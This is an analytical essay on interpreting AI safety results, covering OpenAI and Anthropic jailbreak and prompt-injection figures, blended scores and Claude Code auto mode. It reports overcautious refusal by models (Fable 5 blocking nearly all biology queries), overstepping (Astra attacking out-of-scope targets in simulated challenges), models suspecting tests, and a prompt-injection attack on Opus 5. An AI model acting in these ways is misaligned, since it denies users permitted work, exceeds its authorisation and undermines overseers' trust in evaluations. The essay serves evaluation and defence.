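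Readers of the August card also need to check which version of GPT-5.6 Sol a result describes, because OpenAI kept the July version in its coding and work products under the same name, and the two versions have different results. The August version failed on 8.6% of challenging prompts about sexual content. That figure excludes the effect of a system-level protection that OpenAI adds in ChatGPT to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users.

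### Results for particular groups

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI divides the score on the name-based test of gender stereotyping by 10 to estimate ordinary use. It doesn't adjust the challenging-prompt results in the same card this way. Dividing the 5.2% failure rate for sexual content by 10 would give an estimate of 0.52% for ordinary use, more than seven times the simulated rate. The two tests use different prompts, so this doesn't show that the factor of 10 is wrong for stereotyping, but it does suggest that OpenAI should check the factor against a sample of ordinary conversations.

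OpenAI's tests for users under 18 can't show whether teenagers get safer answers than adults. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 98.7% for self-harm on the under-18 tests and 93.4% on the general ones, but the prompts are different, and the under-18 tests apply rules written for teenagers. To measure equal treatment, OpenAI would have to apply one standard to comparable requests from both groups.

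The under-18 results are more useful for finding the weakest category. The same model's lowest score of the six was 80.8%, on eating disorders, although this was a large improvement on the 63.5% scored by the model it replaced. An average of the six scores would not have shown which category was weakest.

### Jailbreaks

The static jailbreak results show the largest improvements in the Astra card. These are the shares of attacks that each model refused, according to OpenAI:

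| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older models' low scores were to be expected, because OpenAI used automated attackers to write the test's prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests in a separate biology refusal test, compared with 10.3% here. Neither result includes OpenAI's full production safeguards. A journalist could truthfully report either number as the model's rate of safe responses to severe biology requests, but the two would give readers opposite impressions.

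The test favours Astra because nobody developed these attacks against it, and attacks that were developed against it could succeed much more often. Training could also have prepared Astra for the particular attackers. OpenAI guarded against this by taking half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. The card combines the results for the two halves, but even if all of Astra's cybersecurity failures were in the half from the unfamiliar attacker, it would have refused 83% of that half. Familiarity with one attacker therefore can't explain most of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

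The multi-turn test addresses part of this problem by using attackers that respond to the model's answers. These attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI used in training. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts to show how quickly resistance falls as the attacker persists. When it ran a similar test on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that results vary more when the attacker has many attempts, because both the model and the grader must make no mistakes. It called those results "directional rather than definitive".

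Resistance to jailbreaks and behaviour on less hostile requests can move in opposite directions. Astra refused far more of the cybersecurity jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored lower on the production-chat part of OpenAI's cybersecurity safety test (97.0%, down from 98.3%). OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for this test, so the fall may be noise, but the result provides no evidence that the training against attacks also helped in ordinary chats.

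A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. OpenAI notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may come from the smaller model's broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. System cards should therefore report how often a model refuses harmless requests alongside its jailbreak score.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied such a pair for Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. In OpenAI's biology test, which was run without the full safeguards, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests. The two results aren't directly comparable, because SecureBio chose its own requests and measured refusals, whereas OpenAI counted any safe response, so the gap doesn't show that the safeguards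 made Astra less safe.

### The gap between 99.79% and 8.5%

In OpenAI's internal test, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, averaged over queries. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated success rate of 8.5%. Both results are in the same section of the card, but a reader who saw only the first would think Astra much safer than a reader who saw only the second.

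The number of attempts explains only part of the difference. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success on average, 15 independent attempts would succeed in at most 3.1% of scenarios. To reach 8.5%, attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark must have succeeded at least 0.59% of the time on average, nearly three times the internal rate. The attack sets must also differ in difficulty, because OpenAI had safeguards on for the Gray Swan test, so a lack of safeguards can't explain the higher rate.

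One likely cause is how OpenAI trained the model. The attacks in the internal test came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. It is a strong attacker, succeeding in 84% of scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. But OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker of this kind. Astra had therefore been trained against attacks similar to those in the internal test, while Gray Swan's attacks came from a different source.

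Astra's measured improvement also differs between the tests. On the internal test, attack success fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. OpenAI reports the internal result as the defender's success rate, so the 18-fold reduction appears as a modest-looking rise from 96.23% to 99.79%. A few lines later, it reports the Gray Swan result as the attacker's success rate, where lower is better.

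Easy tests can make a vulnerable model look secure. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% of known attacks delivered through connected apps and 91.0% of a stronger set of attacks on search and function calls. Gray Swan's attacks beat the same model 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts. OpenAI has since dropped both July tests because they are too easy for recent models.

On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix about dots, a product in which Astra works continuously on a user's email and other tasks. OpenAI simulated 100 runs, each with 500 emails that included 166 attacks. All 16,600 attacks failed, as did all 2,638 further attempts in which GPT-Red kept revising an email in response to the agent's behaviour.

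If all 16,600 emails were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.02%. But the emails in a run came from one attacker and went to one agent, and counting the 100 runs instead gives a weaker bound of 3% per run. Despite the clean result, OpenAI acknowledges known vulnerabilities in dots in the same appendix. It justifies the launch on the grounds that attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, together with very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. This justification depends on how much effort an attack takes, which zero successes in an automated test could not have established.

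### Health, factual errors and difficult users

HealthBench Professional awards points when an answer meets criteria in a rubric, so Astra's score of 64.7 doesn't mean that it gets 35% of medical questions wrong. Longer answers can collect more points, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score from 68.2. On the general version of HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, scored 3.8 points less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its answers were about 45% shorter, so the lower score may reflect their length rather than weaker medical knowledge.

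For mental health, OpenAI simulates long conversations with what it calls realistic but adversarial users. The word "adversarial" is confusing here because the simulated users represent people who may need help, not attackers, even though the tester makes the conversation difficult on purpose. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so a conversation with one dangerous message in 20 counts as 95% safe. For users at risk of suicide, the share of conversations with no dangerous message would be more informative.

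OpenAI uses "adversarial" in the same way for tests of Astra in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions make mistakes likely. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's standard policy on when to ask the user for confirmation added, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times with it. Users get the policy by default, so the second comparison is the relevant one for them.

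The August card for GPT-5.6 reports factual error rates on three sets: conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, conversations heavy in factual claims, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. Similar results on three differently chosen sets are better evidence of a general improvement than a single result, although all three sets are deliberately hard.

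### Anthropic's results by surface

Anthropic divides its prompt injection results by surface (the kind of environment the model works in, such as a code editor, web browser or desktop). It often also divides them by number of attempts and by whether safeguards were on.

Attack success rates for the same model can differ greatly between settings. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Superalign, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time without safeguards. A company choosing a coding assistant would therefore need different numbers from the system card than one choosing a desktop assistant.

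The clean result for coding did not hold for later models and attackers, since the stronger version of Shade succeeded on most of its coding attempts against Claude Opus 5. The weakest surface also varies. Claude Fable 5.1 was weakest in graphical interfaces on Gray Swan's static benchmark but often failed in coding against Shade.

OpenAI's headline Gray Swan result for Astra combines coding, tool use and computer use. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave a separate result for each, as well as the overall result of 1.0%. Anthropic's format is better for buyers, who usually know which of these they will use. OpenAI's plot of attack success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts is also useful because it shows how much persistence helps the attacker.

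The two companies' overall results are nearly comparable. Their versions of the benchmark were almost the same size, and both allowed 15 attempts. Astra was tested with its safeguards on, and Fable 5.1 without its protections against prompt injection. That difference should have helped Astra, so it can't explain Astra's higher attack success rate of 8.5%. Fable 5.1 is very probably the more resistant model on this benchmark. The cards don't support the same comparison for jailbreaks, because OpenAI's static test uses attacks written against its own earlier models.

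### Summaries and launch posts

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short web page released with the Astra card, makes the same seven points as the card's opening summary. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injections but gives no success rate for either, so readers don't learn that an attacker with 15 attempts still had an 8.5% success rate.

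The overview also leaves out the warning that error rates on challenging prompts do not represent ordinary use. This does little harm, because the overview gives no such error rates and describes the requests as challenging. A more important omission concerns the coding simulation. Both documents report that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the overview does not mention the limitations that arise when a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI clarified the alignment section of the card on September 9, and its summary now mentions these limitations.

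OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no rates for jailbreaks or prompt injections either, although it has dozens of benchmark scores for other abilities. It does include some important test conditions, such as that GPT-5.6 Sol had no production safeguards when it went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a very difficult cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI chose a set of computer tasks specifically to elicit misbehaviour.

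Near the top, the launch post presents Astra's 0% rate on the cybersecurity test as evidence that the model stays within its limits. In the card, OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on this test "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". Another result in the card supports this caution. In simulated cybersecurity challenges by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so its behaviour in a real one could differ.

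The post also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. This benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do rather than factual errors in general. The figures are in a table of alignment results, and their ratio matches a statement elsewhere in the post that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. The post could have made this clear with one line describing the inputs. Without it, many readers would think that Astra gets facts wrong 4.2% of the time.

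Launch posts can also go out of date. OpenAI reported a HealthBench Professional score of 63.4% for Astra at launch, but the card has shown 64.7% since OpenAI corrected a configuration error on September 22. Although the difference is small, the current card is the better source for quoting results.

News coverage sometimes preserves the test conditions better. When TechRepublic reported OpenAI's August prompt injection results for GPT-5.6 Sol, it explained in one sentence that the percentages were shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

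## How can a blended figure mislead a deployment decision?

Suppose a company tests two systems on the same 10,000 prompts, of which 9,800 are ordinary requests and 200 are attacks:

| Prompts | Number | System A's failures | System B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 49 (0.5%) | 147 (1.5%) |
| Adversarial | 200 | 80 (40%) | 10 (5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 129 (1.29%) | 157 (1.57%) |

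System A looks safer because its overall failure rate is lower, but it is eight times as easy to break. This is an example of blended reporting, which presents results from different reference distributions or threat models as a single score or verdict.

Which system is better depends on the product. If only trusted staff will use the product, on the company's own documents, the company should prefer A, which makes a third as many ordinary errors. If the product will read emails from strangers, B is probably the better choice. A company that relied on the pooled rate would choose A in both cases.

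The pooled rates also make the systems look more alike than they are. The pooled gap of 28 failures in 10,000 prompts is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, but the gaps on ordinary prompts and on attacks are both far too large to be due to chance. These two gaps are in opposite directions, so pooling mostly cancels them out. A company that saw only the pooled rates might decide that the systems were equally safe and buy the cheaper one.

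### The mix of prompts

If attacks make up a share *w* of the test, the pooled failure rate is:

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = (1-w)\,R_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,R_{\text{attack}}$$

A is 1 percentage point better on ordinary prompts and 35 points worse on attacks. If *w* is the attacks' share of the test, the two systems tie when 1 − *w* = 35*w*, which makes *w* about 2.8%. With 300 attacks in the 10,000 prompts instead of 200, the pooled rates would be 1.69% for A and 1.61% for B, and B would look safer. With equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, the rates would be 20.25% for A and 3.25% for B.

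Matching the mix to real traffic would not solve the problem, because attackers respond to the system. If A is easy to break, more people will try, and they will reuse whatever works.

The pooled rate also counts a wrong date in a summary the same as a leaked customer file. In the original test, A makes 98 fewer ordinary errors than B but fails under 70 more attacks. B therefore does less harm overall if a successful attack is more than 1.4 times as bad as an ordinary error.

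Blended scores have misranked real models. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared 24 models' scores on an existing safety leaderboard with their results on newly generated harmful prompts. The leaderboard averaged nine tests, seven of whether models refuse harmful requests and two of whether their answers contain harmful language. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.016, so they put a pair of models in the same order about half the time, no better than chance. Using only the seven refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.670, which means the rankings agreed on about five pairs in six.

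The new prompts also measured refusal, so the refusal tests had an advantage in this comparison. The mixed score was useless for predicting refusal, but it might have been better at predicting harmful language. The study documents a misleading ranking but no bad deployment, and public evidence that a company chose the wrong model because of a blended score is hard to find.

### Diluting attacks with easy cases

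The easy cases in a blended score can also be attacks. Suppose a tester takes the 200 attacks in the example and adds 1,800 old ones that no longer work on any model. System A's attack success rate falls from 40% to 4%. Every prompt is still an attack, so the tester could accurately call the test adversarial, and readers would not know that the old attacks had lowered the rate.

Testers of face and iris scanners measure the share of fakes, such as printed photos, that a scanner accepts and the share of genuine users that it rejects. If the two rates are averaged, a scanner that accepts 10% of fakes and rejects no genuine users has the same 5% average as one that accepts no fakes and rejects 10% of genuine users. The 2017 edition of the biometrics standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 deprecated this average, although it remains common in research papers, according to *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026).

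Under the same standard, testers report the success rate of the most effective type of attack (*Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion*, 2019). If printed photos fool a scanner 1% of the time and replayed videos fool it 20% of the time, testers report 20%, no matter how many printed photos they add to the test.

### Reading a static result as an adaptive one

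Static scores can hide how differently two models handle new attacks. Deniz and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 responded safely to 85.5% of their new adversarial prompts, compared with 93.8% for the 1-billion-parameter version. On the static leaderboard, the gap was only 1.1 points. A developer who relied on the leaderboard would have thought model size hardly affected safety.

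The true gap on typical attacks may be smaller than 8.3 points, because the researchers favoured prompts on which models disagreed. They also gave every model the same prompts, and an attacker who adapted to one model at a time would probably do better against both versions.

### Leaving out the attempt budget

Suppose one supplier reports an attack success rate of 2% and another reports 10%, but the first allowed one attempt per scenario and the second allowed 15. With 15 independent attempts, the first supplier's rate could be from 2% to 26%, depending on how concentrated its failures are in a few scenarios. The product with the lower reported rate could therefore be easier to break.

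When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests, even when the partner combined them with 30 public jailbreak techniques. This was good evidence about people who paste in a known jailbreak once, but not about persistent attackers. In the same post, Anthropic described a separate test with an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could start again when blocked, and said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. Someone could easily shorten the first result to "nobody could jailbreak it", which would hide the difference between these kinds of attack.

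### Quoting results for a different set of safeguards

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Prompt injections succeeded 5.83% of the time when Codex reviewed actions automatically and 19.03% of the time in its Full Access mode. A company that planned to use Full Access mode but quoted the lower figure would understate the attack success rate more than threefold.

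A product can also behave differently depending on how customers access it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Developers who called the model from their own software got a refusal unless they turned this fallback on. A test of Anthropic's apps would therefore have been a poor guide to what those developers' customers would see.

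### The Claude Code case

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so users don't have to approve each action.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the agent against prompt injection. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times. Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

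By the rule of three, zero successes puts the success rate below about 0.4%, or about 4% if each scenario's ten runs count as one attempt. These bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, which the attackers had tuned against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even without auto mode's protection, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The zero therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance to these attacks, and the test could show little about what auto mode added.

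Some readers took the result as a sign of something much bigger. Willison called Anthropic's claims big and wrote that he would love to believe the company had solved the problem. He quoted a Twitter post suggesting that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", which is Willison's term for an agent that can see private data, read untrusted material and send information out.

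Later that month, security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Opus 5 in auto mode to run malicious code. He tried three versions five times each, and they succeeded three, three and four times (Cornelißen, 2026, *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*). News reports gave these results as success rates of 60% to 80%. Rehberger cautioned that the samples were small, and the 95% Wilson interval for four successes in five runs is 38% to 96%. Cornelißen also describes a different attack by another researcher, which succeeded in 6 of 10 trials.

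Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios, so both results can be correct. It may also have been a different kind of attack from those the test covered. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never read and followed an attacker's instructions. A much larger test of prompt injections might still have missed it.

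The commissioned test is good evidence that Anthropic's newer models resist attacks developed against an older one. Rehberger's runs show that a skilled attacker can break Opus 5 in auto mode and suggest that the attack is reliable enough to be useful. Fifteen runs are enough for that, but they don't measure how often users will encounter such an attack.

A company deciding whether to replace manual approval with auto mode would learn more from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which 1,053 paid testers saw a dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This result supports using auto mode instead of asking people to approve every step, but not leaving an agent unattended on a machine full of passwords, where a single successful attack could do serious damage.

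Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. According to Crosley's fuller account of the reply, Anthropic considers auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and doesn't expect it to catch determined attacks made up of harmless-looking steps. In Anthropic's view, the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access.

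Rehberger found this hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0% result and called it a mixed message. Crosley thinks the reply was honest but that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. Anthropic's announcement said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Still, the plainer statement that auto mode is not a security guarantee would have been most useful next to the 0%.

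None of these writers reports an attack on a real user. The case shows how easily people can read too much into a clean result. Doing so could harm users, but no one has shown that it has.

### Attack results mistaken for everyday risk

The opposite mistake is to read a worst-case result as typical behaviour. The 80% in the news about Claude Code is the share of runs in which the attack succeeded on a website built for it. Someone who remembers only the number might conclude that asking Claude Code to summarise a web page usually leads to a successful attack. If one in a million of the pages that people ask about were like this website, fewer than one request in a million would.

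Rates measured only on suspicious cases can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Without the context that these sessions were flagged, the 6.3% figure would suggest that about one in 16 coding sessions contain such an action.

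In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode missed 7% of synthetic attacks, but Anthropic explicitly warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic. The real rate isn't necessarily lower. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic had earlier reported that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in production. The two rates may have been for different versions of auto mode facing different dangers, so neither sets an upper or lower limit on the other.

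*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts and found a miss rate well above the production figure of 17%. This shows a weakness when instructions are unclear, but it doesn't show that the production figure was wrong.

A miss rate is also a share of dangerous actions, not of all actions. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At a 17% miss rate, auto mode would let through about two of them and block eight. At the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic reported for production, it would also block about 40 harmless actions. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, even though the classifier is right about 99.6% of harmless actions.

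### The cost of safeguards to ordinary users

In June 2026, a single reported bypass cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all users on June 12, three days after launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

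Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison is the right one because a jailbreak matters less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. It is therefore impossible to tell whether officials mistook a narrow failure for a general one or had other reasons. The harm to users is well documented, but it followed from one attack result, not from a blended score.

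Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety around the dangerous ones.

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards affected less than 5% of sessions on average. In a service with a million daily sessions, that could be almost 50,000 a day. Some of those would involve requests that Anthropic was right to block, so 5% is an upper limit on the share of sessions with false alarms.

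The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. A biology company that relied on the 5% figure would have expected trouble in one session in 20, but would have found the model nearly useless for its main work.

Benchmark averages can hide this burden too. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the requests that Fable 5 refused and once counting each refusal as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

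Strict safeguards can be worthwhile even if most of the requests they block are harmless. Anthropic argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much harm an attacker could do with the model's help, which an attack success rate does not measure.

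In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The company says it checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful requests and research with dangerous uses, but it gave no attack success rates for the old and new versions. Outsiders can therefore see how much ordinary users gained, but not whether the model became easier to jailbreak.

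## Should the three be judged in a single assessment?

A single assessment may be sound even if one blended figure is badly constructed. The three kinds of result might be correlated, so that one could substitute for the others. Resistance to attack may mean little if the system isn't useful, and attackers are part of a system's normal traffic. The average and the worst case can also be put on one mathematical scale, and somebody has to decide whether to release the model.

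### Do the scores move together?

If models that make few ordinary errors also resist attacks and treat groups equally, a tester could run the cheapest test and infer the other results. This idea had some early support. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University tested 30 language models on HELM, their 2022 benchmark, and found strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness. But they tested robustness with small changes such as typing errors, not with attacks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability, and warned that developers could present gains in general ability as progress in safety.

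Even a strong correlation is a poor guide to a choice between two models. If two scores jointly follow a bell curve with correlation *r*, the chance that a pair of models comes in the same order on both is:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the two measures would rank about one pair of models in five in opposite orders. The correlation is likely to be weaker among the few leading models a company is choosing between, because much of it comes from large new models beating small old ones on both measures.

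*Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives an example from models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. Models that were more accurate on clean data were usually also more accurate on imperfect inputs. But several of the best models lost accuracy faster, and after adjusting for starting accuracy, the relation became negative. A model that fell from 90% to 75% would still be more accurate than one that fell from 80% to 72%, but it would have lost nearly twice as much accuracy.

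### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that robustness and accuracy can be incompatible. In their example, a classifier chooses between two labels. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly related to the label. A classifier that averages the weak features can be right more than 99% of the time, because their errors mostly cancel out.

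An attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount can make all the weak features point to the wrong label. The same shift is too small to reverse the strong feature. If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, any classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most *δ* has a limited accuracy under attack:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For *p* = 0.95, accuracy under attack is at most 19*δ*. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. Ranking these classifiers by ordinary accuracy would put the most vulnerable one first.

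Researchers disagree about how well this example applies to real data. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes that the altered inputs are proper adversarial examples. In some of them, every feature points to the other label after the change, so it is doubtful that the original label is still correct. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", because images of different classes in the standard collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

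Despite both objections, an accuracy test can't replace a robustness test. Even if a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust, a tester still has to check whether a particular one is. In practice, training against attacks has often reduced accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples but reduced it when there were many. The 2022 survey *A.I. Robustness* lists several studies that found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, including a comparison of 18 image classifiers.

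Training against attacks can also affect groups unequally. The survey describes work, apparently by Xu and colleagues (2021), in which such training could make both accuracy and robustness differ severely between groups of data. In another study it covers, researchers tried to reduce the differences between classes by weighting them differently in training, and overall performance fell. All three quantities traded off against each other here. This is a reason for developers to measure group differences again after such training. However, the groups in this research were mostly kinds of image, such as cats and cars, so it doesn't show that a chatbot trained to resist jailbreaks will serve some people worse.

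### Recent models

Anthropic's recent releases show no consistent relation between resisting prompt injection and refusing malicious requests, although a reader might expect the two to move together. The table compares three models with their predecessors, using the summaries in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5:

| Model (compared with) | Resisting prompt injection | Refusing malicious requests | Helping with legitimate requests |
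|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Opus 4.7) | Somewhat worse | Better | No clear comparison |
| Sonnet 5 (Sonnet 4.6) | Better | Much better in coding tests on cybersecurity | Worse in the same tests |
| Opus 5.5 (Opus 5) | Similar or better on every reported test | Worst of the models tested | Best of the models tested, on security tasks |

Opus 5.5 is the clearest case. It refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison. But *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, which might lead a reader to assume that it was also harder to misuse. A model that follows its user more faithfully may be better at ignoring outsiders and worse at refusing the user, which could explain both results. Anthropic ran the malicious-request tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so they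 don't show that the finished product is easier to misuse.

Results moved in different directions even within a single kind of test. In long-conversation tests, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. It was also slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Three releases are too few to estimate a correlation, but enough to show that nobody can safely infer one of these results from another.

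An independent test of jailbreaks gives a similar picture. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attackers to seek help with 7,826 harmful aims. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, considered the answer harmful. These are the results for the two types of attack that all three models faced:

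| Model | Persistent attacker that adapts to replies | One persuasive rewording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to jailbreak. Yet for Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reported gains over the same generation in political even-handedness and in accuracy on its bias benchmark. Anyone who took those gains as a sign of general progress in safety would have wrongly expected jailbreaks to become harder.

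Franco used the same attacking model against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 but a newer one against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The models also had different weaknesses. Opus 4.8 was weaker on software exploits and ransomware, Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. Franco therefore presents the results as a description of robustness and warns against reading them as a single safety score.

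### A model that refuses everything

A low attack success rate is only impressive if the model is still useful, because a model that never answers can't be jailbroken and an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. This is a strong reason to judge attack resistance and usefulness together.

In Franco's results, most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against the persistent attacker came from declining to reply at all. Fable 5 replied to 56.1% of the attacker's attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. When the models did reply, the attacker's success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

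Declining is the right response to a harmful request, so the advantage is real. But because all of Franco's requests had harmful aims, the study can't show whether Fable 5 would also have declined harmless ones. Other evidence suggests it often would, since Anthropic launched the model with nearly all biology queries blocked. In one-shot persuasion, the gaps between the models stayed just as wide when Franco counted only the prompts they had answered, so refusals don't explain those gaps.

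The system card for GPT-6 Astra plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. OpenAI describes Astra as a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning it is better on at least one measure and worse on neither. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless or judgmental caveats.

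If one model is a Pareto improvement on another, it is better however we weigh refusals of harmless requests against harmful answers. The chart can't show which model is better when each does better on one measure. For example, Sonnet 5 refuses more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6, but also more legitimate ones.

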